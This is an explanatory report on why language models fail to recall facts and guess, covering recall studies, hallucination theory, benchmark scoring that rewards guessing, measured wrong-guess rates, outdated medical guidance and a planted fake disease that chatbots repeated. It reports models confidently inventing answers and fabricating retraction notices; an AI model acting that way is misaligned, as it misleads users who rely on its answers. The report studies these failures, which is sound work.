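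The researchers asked 13 models from Google and OpenAI every question eight times with reasoning switched on and eight times with it off. (With reasoning on, a model writes out intermediate text before it answers.) Another model graded the answers, about 4.5 million of them. The researchers counted a fact as encoded if a model, with reasoning off, answered at least one of the two encoding questions correctly more than half the time. They counted it as recalled only if the model answered each of the four recall questions correctly more than half the time.

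| | Not encoded | Encoded but not recalled | Recalled only with reasoning | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

(In the remaining 1% or less of cases, a model failed the encoding test but answered correctly after reasoning.)

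The strongest models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had encoded between 95% and 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. GPT-5.2 had encoded about 92%. Among Google's small open Gemma models, a larger size mainly improved encoding. The 27-billion-parameter version had encoded far more facts than the 1-billion-parameter one, but it also had more encoded facts that it could not recall.

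The researchers compared common facts, the 20% from the most visited Wikipedia pages, with rare facts, the 20% from the least visited. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the common facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the common ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points.

Multiplying the two rates shows that the model both stored and recalled 84% of popular facts and 60% of rare ones. About 19 points of that 24-point gap come from failures of recall, and 5 from facts the model had not stored. The gap in recall was also larger than the gap in storage for nine of the other models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which had failed to store many of the rare facts. Older studies usually attributed poor results on rare facts to a lack of storage, which may well have been right for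 the models of the time.

Some of the difference between encoding and recall comes from how the researchers define them. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes at least one of two questions with about 100 words of helpful context, but it counts as recalling the fact only if it passes all four recall questions without that context. The comparison between popular and rare facts is more reliable because the same requirements apply to both. However, encoding scores are close to 100%, which makes any encoding gap between popular and rare facts hard to detect.

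### Questions asked in reverse

A model learns by predicting the next word, so a sentence saying that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club trains it to produce the club's name after the band's, but not the reverse. Researchers call the resulting weakness the reversal curse. In WikiProfile, every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the reverse questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse.

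This disadvantage disappeared in the multiple-choice versions, where nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions. The researchers conclude that a model stores the link between the two names in both directions but fails to recall it in one. Multiple choice is weak evidence for that, because when "Oasis" is among the options, a model can start from Oasis and recall where it first played, which is the direction it learned.

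Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. In the experiment on invented biographies, by contrast, the wording of the training text mattered a great deal. Other websites probably repeat many Wikipedia facts in their own words, which may explain the difference.

### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered between 40% and 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly. It helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall of encoded rare facts by 20 points and of popular ones by 11, narrowing the gap from 21 points to 12.5. For GPT-5, the gap between direct and reverse questions shrank from 9 points to 2.

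Naming a bassist involves no steps to work through, so it is not obvious why reasoning should help. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found two reasons why it does in experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

One reason that reasoning before answering improves recall is the extra computation. A model performs a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so writing more tokens before the answer gives it more calculation. In one experiment, researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a set of simpler ones. Writing the sentence only once helped less, and very long stretches of filler worked less well than moderate ones.

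The other cause is that related facts can lead the model to the answer. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from that reasoning, deleted the statement that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. It again named Birendra. When given meaningless filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

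The model produces these helpful facts itself, so some of them may be false. On the harder questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. On the simpler questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Much of this difference arises because models make more errors on hard questions, both in the facts they produce and in their final answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared repeated attempts at the same question. On a topic with little written about it, a model probably has fewer related facts to draw on and gets more of them wrong, so reasoning may help less there than it does on average.

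Reasoning also helps much less with facts that a model has not encoded. In WikiProfile, it led reasoning models to correct answers for at most 20% of these facts.

### Facts that are not on Wikipedia

WikiProfile covers only Wikipedia, which developers probably favour when they choose training data. The researchers also selected facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could test small models too. Even a "rare" fact in this test, which comes from a page with few visitors, appears in one of the world's best-known reference works. The finding that large models have stored nearly all the facts tested therefore comes from a favourable sample, and the researchers warn that it may not extend to other collections of text.

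Some facts, such as a dosage in a single specialist journal or a rule of a minor court, may appear only a few times in a model's training data, in one wording and among millions of other details. The training experiments suggest that the model may not store such facts at all. If it doesn't, neither reasoning nor a better question could recover them from its parameters.

Results from specialist fields fit this explanation but do not prove it. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on rare knowledge by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, describes a test in which open models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases even though the prompt listed the relevant symptoms. It also reports that models that do well on standard bar exam questions often hallucinate about local statutes and lower-court procedures. In both cases, the models might have lacked the facts, failed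 to recall them or reasoned badly.

A version of WikiProfile built from medical journals or court records could help to distinguish between these possibilities. The researchers designed their method so that others could apply it to specialist texts, and they estimate that testing a leading model costs about $500. Anyone doing this would still need evidence that the documents were in the model's training data, because otherwise the model might lack a fact only because it was never trained on it.

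## Why does a chatbot guess instead of saying it does not know?

When chatbots lack a fact, many give a plausible wrong answer instead of saying they do not know. One cause is pre-training, which teaches a model to write text like its training data, where people seldom admit that they do not know something. Another is that most tests of language models score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which gives developers who want high scores a reason to encourage guessing. These causes do not make guessing inevitable, since the wrong-guess rates of leading models on one set of hard questions in late 2026 ranged from about 4% to 59%.

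### Good predictions can be false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful to someone typing that sentence. But if a model writes the whole sentence by choosing a likely name, dish, restaurant and day, the sentence is almost certainly false. The model uses the same probabilities to predict the next word in someone else's text and to write its own, and pre-training adjusts them for prediction.

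Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary because no rule would let anyone work them out. By contrast, a rule determines whether 572 is smaller than 120,523, so a model that has learned the rule has no statistical reason to get the comparison wrong.

The result applies to models that are calibrated in a special sense, meaning that information the model produces with probability z appears, on average, in a fraction z of naturally written documents. New documents keep introducing facts that no earlier document contained, so a calibrated model must give some probability to statements that are not in its training data. Otherwise it would produce the facts in that data more often than people write them. But the model cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods.

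A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the chance that a new document will contain a fact missing from the training data. It divides the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data by the number of documents. To see why this works, suppose we remove one document at random. The chance that none of the others contains its fact equals the share of documents whose fact appears only once. The next document someone writes is in almost the same position, so its chance of containing a new fact is about the same.

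For n training documents, the simplest version of the result is that, with at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The last two terms are tiny when the collection is large and possible falsehoods far outnumber facts. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training data contain no errors, that each document holds at most one arbitrary fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. Real training data contain errors, which would tend to raise the hallucination rate further.

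The formula gives different predictions for different kinds of fact. If half of all reports about people's lunches appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Few titles of academic papers appear only once, because they are repeated in catalogues, on CVs and in other papers' reference lists. The formula therefore doesn't explain why models often invent titles, as GPT-4o did in its reviews of mental disorders, so there must be other causes. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity, and the training experiments on invented biographies suggest that a model may not store a fact it has seen only a few times.

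### Producing only true statements is harder than recognising them

In 2025 Kalai and Vempala extended the argument with two more researchers at OpenAI, where Kalai now works. They compared writing with a simpler task, in which a model has to tell valid statements from errors. Half of the test items are valid statements from the training data, and half are plausible errors picked at random. The model's own probabilities supply the answers. If V is the number of valid statements and E the number of possible errors, the model accepts a statement when its probability exceeds 1/E and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues proved that

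error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

The proof considers the two mistakes a judge can make. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, so it will sometimes write the statement. That probability is more than twice the statement's 1/(2E) share of the test, which gives the factor of 2. If the model rejects true statements, it gives them too little probability, at most 1/E each. A calibrated model still has to give the rejected statements as a group about as much probability as the training text does. The true ones account for at most V/E in total, so the rest goes to false ones.

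A model that never wrote anything false would be very good at telling true statements from false ones. This is realistic for some kinds of statement. Spelling, for example, follows patterns, so models can recognise misspellings and rarely produce them. But birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person never appears in the training data, no method could distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

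A model can also fail the judging task because it is poorly suited to the task. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly. More documents about DeepSeek would not have helped, so errors of this kind have little to do with how specialised a topic is.

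### The birthday example

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a more precise result. Suppose the training data mention birthdays N times, and let s be the share of those mentions that concern someone whose birthday appears only once. Then, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

As a rule of thumb, if 200 of 1,000 mentions are the only one for that person, s is 20%, and the pre-trained model should get about a fifth of birthday questions wrong, or more. Strictly, the formula proves nothing for so small a collection, because the third term is about 2.4 and makes the right-hand side negative. With a billion mentions and the same s, that term shrinks to 0.005, and a perfectly calibrated model would err at least 19% of the time. (The 2023 formula is no use for birthdays at any size, because its third term would be 300/364.)

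The model may have learned all 200 of the birthdays that appeared only once in its training data. Their number indicates how often a question will be about a birthday that the training data never gave. If the model also failed to learn some of the 200, its error rate will be higher.

The 20% is also an average weighted towards famous people, because it assumes that users ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. Someone who asks only about little-known people should expect a much higher error rate. Kalai and colleagues proved that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum error rate, so in this simplified setting the share of facts mentioned only once is a reasonable estimate of the error rate as well as a lower limit.

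### Does the result apply to chatbots?

A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues use this example to reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The program avoids errors because it isn't built to match the training text.

Their formula allows for abstention, since the training data can include "I don't know" as a reply. But a calibrated model abstains only about as often as the text it learned from, and Kalai and Vempala note that writers rarely begin a sentence and then retract it because they don't know how it ends. Post-training can change this by teaching a model to abstain far more often than people do in writing. The model then no longer matches its training text, so the formula sets no useful minimum for its errors.

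Pre-training keeps δ small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements it accepts, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the mismatch. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since the model was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after post-training.

The title of the 2023 paper can therefore mislead. A chatbot that is calibrated in the everyday sense, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, does not have to hallucinate, because it can decline to answer whenever its confidence is low.

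The 2023 framework also uses "fact" unusually. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same mathematics, explains that the word means any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. By this definition, a model trained only on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The definition matches the ordinary meaning of "fact" only if the documents are accurate and complete.

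### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach models to say they do not know, so the mathematics of pre-training does not explain why finished chatbots still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing to the way developers test chatbots. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, none of them in autumn, when Kalai was born.

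Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore scores more on average than an abstention. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns an average of 1/365 of a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty.

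Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests, including exams in science and mathematics and a test of software repairs. Nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. It could give some credit for "I don't know", but under its instructions that reply might still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

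They propose a penalty for wrong answers that depends on a stated confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 60% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
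|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

With a threshold of 75%, a model that is 60% sure should abstain, while one that is 80% sure should answer. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Some Indian entrance exams penalise wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and researchers had already used such penalties in special tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the threshold. Otherwise, a cautious model and a bold one are each best under some unstated penalty, and nobody can say which behaved correctly. They also want the penalties in the main tests that developers compete on, because a few separate hallucination tests cannot outweigh many others that reward guessing.

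The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't prove that these tests make chatbots guess. The 2025 paper includes no experiment that trains the same model under both scoring rules. Developers also compete on much the same tests, yet their models differ widely in how often they guess, so other training choices must matter too.

Some rankings have started to penalise wrong guesses. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's overall score for a model now depends partly on the AA-Omniscience test. Accuracy on that test counts for 10% of the overall score, and a low wrong-guess rate counts for 5%. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the other 30, one more correct answer would raise its overall score by 0.1 points, while one wrong answer would lower it by 0.17. A guess would therefore raise its expected score only if the chance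 of being right were above 62.5%. HLE-Diamond, another knowledge and reasoning test in the same ranking, has a weight of 10% and still gives no credit for abstaining.

### Familiar names and missing facts

Two studies found signals inside a model that distinguish names it has facts about from names it doesn't. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that respond to a recognisable concept, then strengthened or weakened them and observed how the answers changed.

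In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested small Gemma 2 models from Google on the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model could give correct facts about it and unknown if it could not. Some features inside the models responded to known names and others to unknown ones, across all four categories. When the researchers strengthened an "unknown" feature, the chatbot version refused to answer questions about known names. Strengthening a "known" feature made it invent facts about unknown ones. The researchers had identified these features using the pre-trained version, which suggests that post-training teaches a model to refuse by building on a signal that already exists.

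*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default. Features linked to being unable to answer are active when a user asks a question, and features that respond to a familiar name suppress them. The model correctly answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features, it answered that Batkin plays chess.

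This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but cannot recall the requested fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Probably his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model could not recall one of his papers.

The same failure could explain why specialised questions are so risky. Document counts by Kandpal and colleagues suggest that having many documents about a name does not help a model with a fact that few of them contain. Those documents may still make the name familiar enough for the model to answer. Consistent with this, Fan and colleagues found that models guess more on niche items than on invented ones.

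Both studies of features used models from 2024. Lindsey and colleagues traced only selected prompts, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It remains uncertain how much of a current chatbot's guessing comes from this mechanism.

### How often models guess on expert questions

AA-Omniscience was designed to measure guessing as well as knowledge. Its original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these domains partly for their economic importance, since together they account for 44% of American wages.

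An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources. They were meant to be questions that only an expert in the field could answer. The agent tested their difficulty on models from several developers, and it rewrote or removed unclear ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a Privy Council case from 2020. It dropped a question about when a page of software documentation was last edited, because the answer depended on the source rather than on knowledge of the subject.

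The models were told that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer, yet 35 of the 36 models in the November 2025 launch attempted at least 65% of the questions. The table shows four of these models, and its last column can be calculated from the other two.

| | Accuracy | Wrong-guess rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 |
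| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, although it was slightly less accurate than both. Only two other models, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, scored above zero, and all the rest gave more wrong answers than right ones.

No model led in every domain. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. An overall ranking could therefore lead a doctor or an engineer to choose the wrong model. The domains are harder to compare because the agent selected questions for difficulty. A lower score in law than in health might only mean that the law questions were harder.

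Among models with published sizes, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently guess less. Jackson and colleagues point to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had a higher net score than larger and newer Kimi models because its wrong-guess rate was only 51%.

The test is limited because all its questions are in English and many of its sources come from the United States and Britain. GPT-5 wrote the questions, so their wording might also suit OpenAI's models better than others.

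### From November 2025 to December 2026

Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook the models in the launch results with a net score of 13, mainly because it knew more, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a wrong-guess rate 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 56% and 55% in Artificial Analysis' results. Google evidently made the model guess much less without losing much of what it could answer, which is good evidence that guessing and ignorance are separate problems.

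Accuracy also kept rising. In Artificial Analysis' results, the best score on the original questions reached 57% with GPT-5.5 and later 67% with Claude Fable 5.1, a figure recorded after the release of GPT-6 Astra. In October 2026 the firm introduced version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Most models therefore score lower on it, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

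Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, the net scores on the two sets differed by 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that developers gained an advantage by training on the public ones.

As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on version 1.1, with 79% at its maximum setting. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest wrong-guess rates, about 4%. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). It published the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

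| | Wrong-guess rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 4% |

The rate for Claude Fable 5.2 follows from its accuracy and its net score of 67. The two rows for Gemini 4 Carbon suggest that the same model can guess more when it reasons for longer, but two figures are too few to show a pattern.

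Developers may use the term "hallucination rate" for a different measure. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2%, which Fortune (2026) reported the company changed to 2% within hours. Both figures are too far below the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra to be the same measure, so comparing them would mislead readers about both models.

### The cost of abstaining

A chatbot can achieve a low wrong-guess rate without knowing the answers if it declines nearly every hard question, but its users then have to look elsewhere. In Artificial Analysis' later results on the original questions, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

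The choice is harder among strong models. Claude Fable 5.2 gives about 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones per 100 questions. The Gemini 4 models with 4% rates give at most four wrong answers, but their net scores are no higher than 64, so they can answer at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. One that got 60 right would give between one and two wrong answers and leave nearly all the rest unanswered.

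Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 and the imagined Gemini about 58. With a penalty of 3 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 75%, Claude scores about 43 and Gemini 55. Someone looking for ideas to check later might prefer Claude, and someone who will act on the answer at once might prefer Gemini. Jackson and colleagues have considered reducing the penalty in their net score to half a point, which would favour models that answer more.

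Some theoretical work suggests that developers cannot entirely avoid this choice. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

However, a chatbot has options between a full answer and silence. It can leave out a doubtful detail, ask what the user means, or offer two candidates and say it is unsure which is right. Tests that sort replies into right, wrong and unanswered give little credit for this. In AA-Omniscience, a model that says it is unsure but names two candidates gets the same zero as one that says nothing, even though a user could look up both candidates.

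## What happens when the training data are wrong, outdated or one-sided?

A chatbot gives some false answers because it learned them from false or outdated documents. On a famous subject, accurate pages usually far outnumber inaccurate ones, but on an obscure subject, a handful of inaccurate pages may be most of what a model learns from. Better training data would prevent many of these errors, but a model would still guess when it lacked a fact.

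### Learned errors and made-up errors

Questions about things that do not exist show how often models make up answers, because their training data cannot contain an answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test of 57 models on 200 invented names of microbe species. The prompt allowed the models to reply "NA" for an unknown species. They did so in 66% of about 11,400 replies and classified the non-existent species in the other 34%. The rate of such made-up classifications ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama 3.2 model.

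A learned error repeats a false claim that people wrote in the training data. Under the narrow definition in HalluLens, this is not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data, but the user still gets a false answer.

Outsiders can seldom prove whether an error came from the training data or from a guess, since most developers do not publish their data. Faulty data are a more likely cause if several models make the same error, because their training data overlap, or if one model repeats the error each time it is asked. When DeepSeek guessed Adam Kalai's birthday, by contrast, it gave three different dates. Neither sign is conclusive, because a model can also make the same plausible guess every time.

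### Misconceptions that many pages repeat

The best-known test of learned errors is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin and colleagues released in 2021. Its questions invite common myths, misconceptions and conspiracy theories. *DISCO* (2025) gives the example of a question about which company makes the objectively best razor a man can get. No razor is objectively best, but models often answered "Gillette", probably because so many documents in their training data repeat the company's advertising slogan. Razors are well documented, so the error probably didn't come from a shortage of data.

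The early results are out of date. In 2025 the test's creators released a version in which a model chooses between one correct and one incorrect answer. Current models score close to the human level on it, according to *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026).

However, Namjoo and colleagues also found that many of the answers can be identified as true or false from their wording alone. They built a simple statistical classifier that used only six features of each answer, such as its length and the number of negative words, and no information from the questions. It sorted 68.9% of the answers correctly into true and false, where chance would give 50%. Negative words helped most, since the right reply to a question about a myth is often that something does not happen. The researchers have published a reduced set of 476 questions on which the six features barely help.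 *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) adds that there is evidence of contamination, meaning that test material has entered training data. A high score on TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence that a model no longer repeats misconceptions.

### Medical advice that has changed

Advice that was correct can be wrong a few years later. Medical societies revise their guidelines, but the old versions stay online, along with the articles that cite them.

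*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with 721 multiple-choice questions about changes between successive versions of real guidelines. Each question offered the current recommendation, the superseded one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". The table shows three of the 14 models. In the remaining cases, the model gave no valid answer.

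| | Current advice | Superseded advice | Other wrong answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 58.2% | 22.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% |

GPT-5 chose the superseded advice about five times as often as the other two wrong answers combined. A model picking at random among the three would choose it half as often as the other two combined. Most of GPT-5's wrong answers on this test therefore seem to be learned, while the small Gemma model seems to have guessed more. GPT-5 might also have chosen the old advice because it sounds more plausible than the other wrong answers, which a language model wrote for the test.

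Models were less accurate on newer guidelines, but accuracy declined gradually, with no sharp drop at the date when a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training data because writers have had less time to cite them.

Models also often seem to know a recommendation without knowing when it applied, so the problem is not simply that old advice crowds out the new. When the researchers asked what a guideline had recommended in a given earlier year, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidelines. In a related test, the researchers asked GPT-5 about old and new recommendations for every year from 2000 to 2026. It switched from one to the other at about the right time in fewer than 4% of cases.

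Such errors can delay treatment or lead to the wrong one. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a cancer case in which a model with outdated knowledge might require a radioiodine scan before treatment, although under current guidance the scan should not automatically postpone treatment. The model could also support its advice with evidence that was valid under the earlier standard. Chatbots probably make similar errors about laws that have since been amended, but these studies tested only medicine.

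### Retracted papers

A retraction notice is one short document, while the retracted paper may already have years of citations and news coverage. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) asked three open models whether each of 161 retracted papers had been retracted. Thelwall chose papers that had attracted a lot of public attention, to give the models the best chance of knowing. The retractions came at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

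GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. All three correctly identified the same 14 papers as retracted, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. This suggests that they learned about a few retractions from similar training data.

Even when chatbots correctly said a paper had been retracted, they often invented the reasons. Gemma 3 attributed one retraction to concerns about reproducibility and fabricated data, but the journal's notice cited concerns about how the paper described its materials and measurements, and whether its electrical data were reliable. Chatbots wrongly said a paper had been retracted in only about 0.1% of the usable answers about sound papers, but some of those answers included a complete fabricated retraction notice.

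The results may understate what the models had stored about retractions. Thelwall gave them each paper's title and abstract, and they often replied that the text contained no sign of a retraction, as though they had searched only that text. He didn't test whether they would rely on the retracted findings when answering a scientific question. A chatbot that searches the web can check whether a paper has been retracted, but it may not do so.

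### A disease that does not exist

Researchers at the University of Gothenburg invented a disease called bixonimania to test how chatbots handle planted false material. The disease supposedly gave people sore, itchy eyes after too much time looking at screens, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the material consisted of two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review), and calls the information painfully obviously wrong.

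ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot presented bixonimania, a fabricated disease, as real, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India also cited the preprints about it as genuine in a journal article, which the journal later retracted. Before the retraction, anyone collecting training data could have picked up the article as further evidence that the disease existed.

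The experiment shows that a few documents can be enough to mislead a chatbot when nothing else exists on a subject. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training data, because a chatbot with web search could have found the false pages without being trained on them. No one can repeat the experiment with the same disease, because news articles about the hoax now far outnumber the original pages.

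### Why a few pages matter more on an obscure topic

Suppose that a model repeats each claim in proportion to the number of training pages that make it. This is a simplification, but it shows why obscure topics are more exposed. If a pages are accurate and f pages make the same false claim, the model gives the false answer with probability

f / (a + f)

| Accurate pages | One false page | Five false pages |
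|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 1% | 5% |
| 4 | 20% | 56% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Five false pages make almost no difference to a subject with 10,000 accurate ones, but on a subject with only four accurate pages they make up 56% of the total. Reaching that share on the larger subject would take 12,500 false pages. An invented disease belongs in the last row, because doctors have no reason to write that it doesn't exist until someone claims that it does.

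It also matters whether the wrong pages agree with one another. Imagine ten pages about a minor composer, five with the right birth date and five with a wrong one. If the five wrong pages all give different dates, the right date is still the most likely answer. If all five copied the same mistake, the right and wrong dates are tied.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a solution containing an error. Krestnikov then compared the probability a model gave to the correct solution with the total probability it gave to all the wrong solutions the errors could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a probability of 50%.

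When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters favoured the correct solution (59%), while smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the figure was between 44% and 49%, so no model favoured the correct solution. The correct solution did somewhat better against a different false rule in another experiment, so consistent errors do not always persist. The models were also tiny, and the results may not apply to facts such as birth dates, which don't follow rules as mathematics does. Still, the main result suggests that training removes some scattered mistakes but may do little about a falsehood that many documents repeat in the same form.

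Models also give some pages more weight than others. In *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), models learned faster from formal text with few spelling mistakes, and favoured its claims when documents disagreed. The preference was stronger in larger models. It would usually help, since careful writing is often more accurate, but it also makes models more likely to favour a false claim written up as a scientific paper. Style can mislead models after training too. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study of 20 models in which safety filters could not reliably tell true medical claims from fabricated ones written in familiar clinical language.

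A model might recognise that a page is unreliable from errors elsewhere on it. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had labelled about 2% of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance, so one falsehood is a reason to doubt the rest of the article. But a model can use this clue only if it knows enough about the subject to notice the first falsehood, which is less likely on an obscure topic.

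The simple formula exaggerates the danger in one respect, because a model may fail to learn a claim that appears on only a few pages, whether it is true or false. The model might then give a wrong answer because it guessed, rather than because it learned a false claim.

### Smaller languages and less documented regions

Training data can also be one-sided without being false. English dominates the web, but findings conflict on whether models make more errors in languages with less text.

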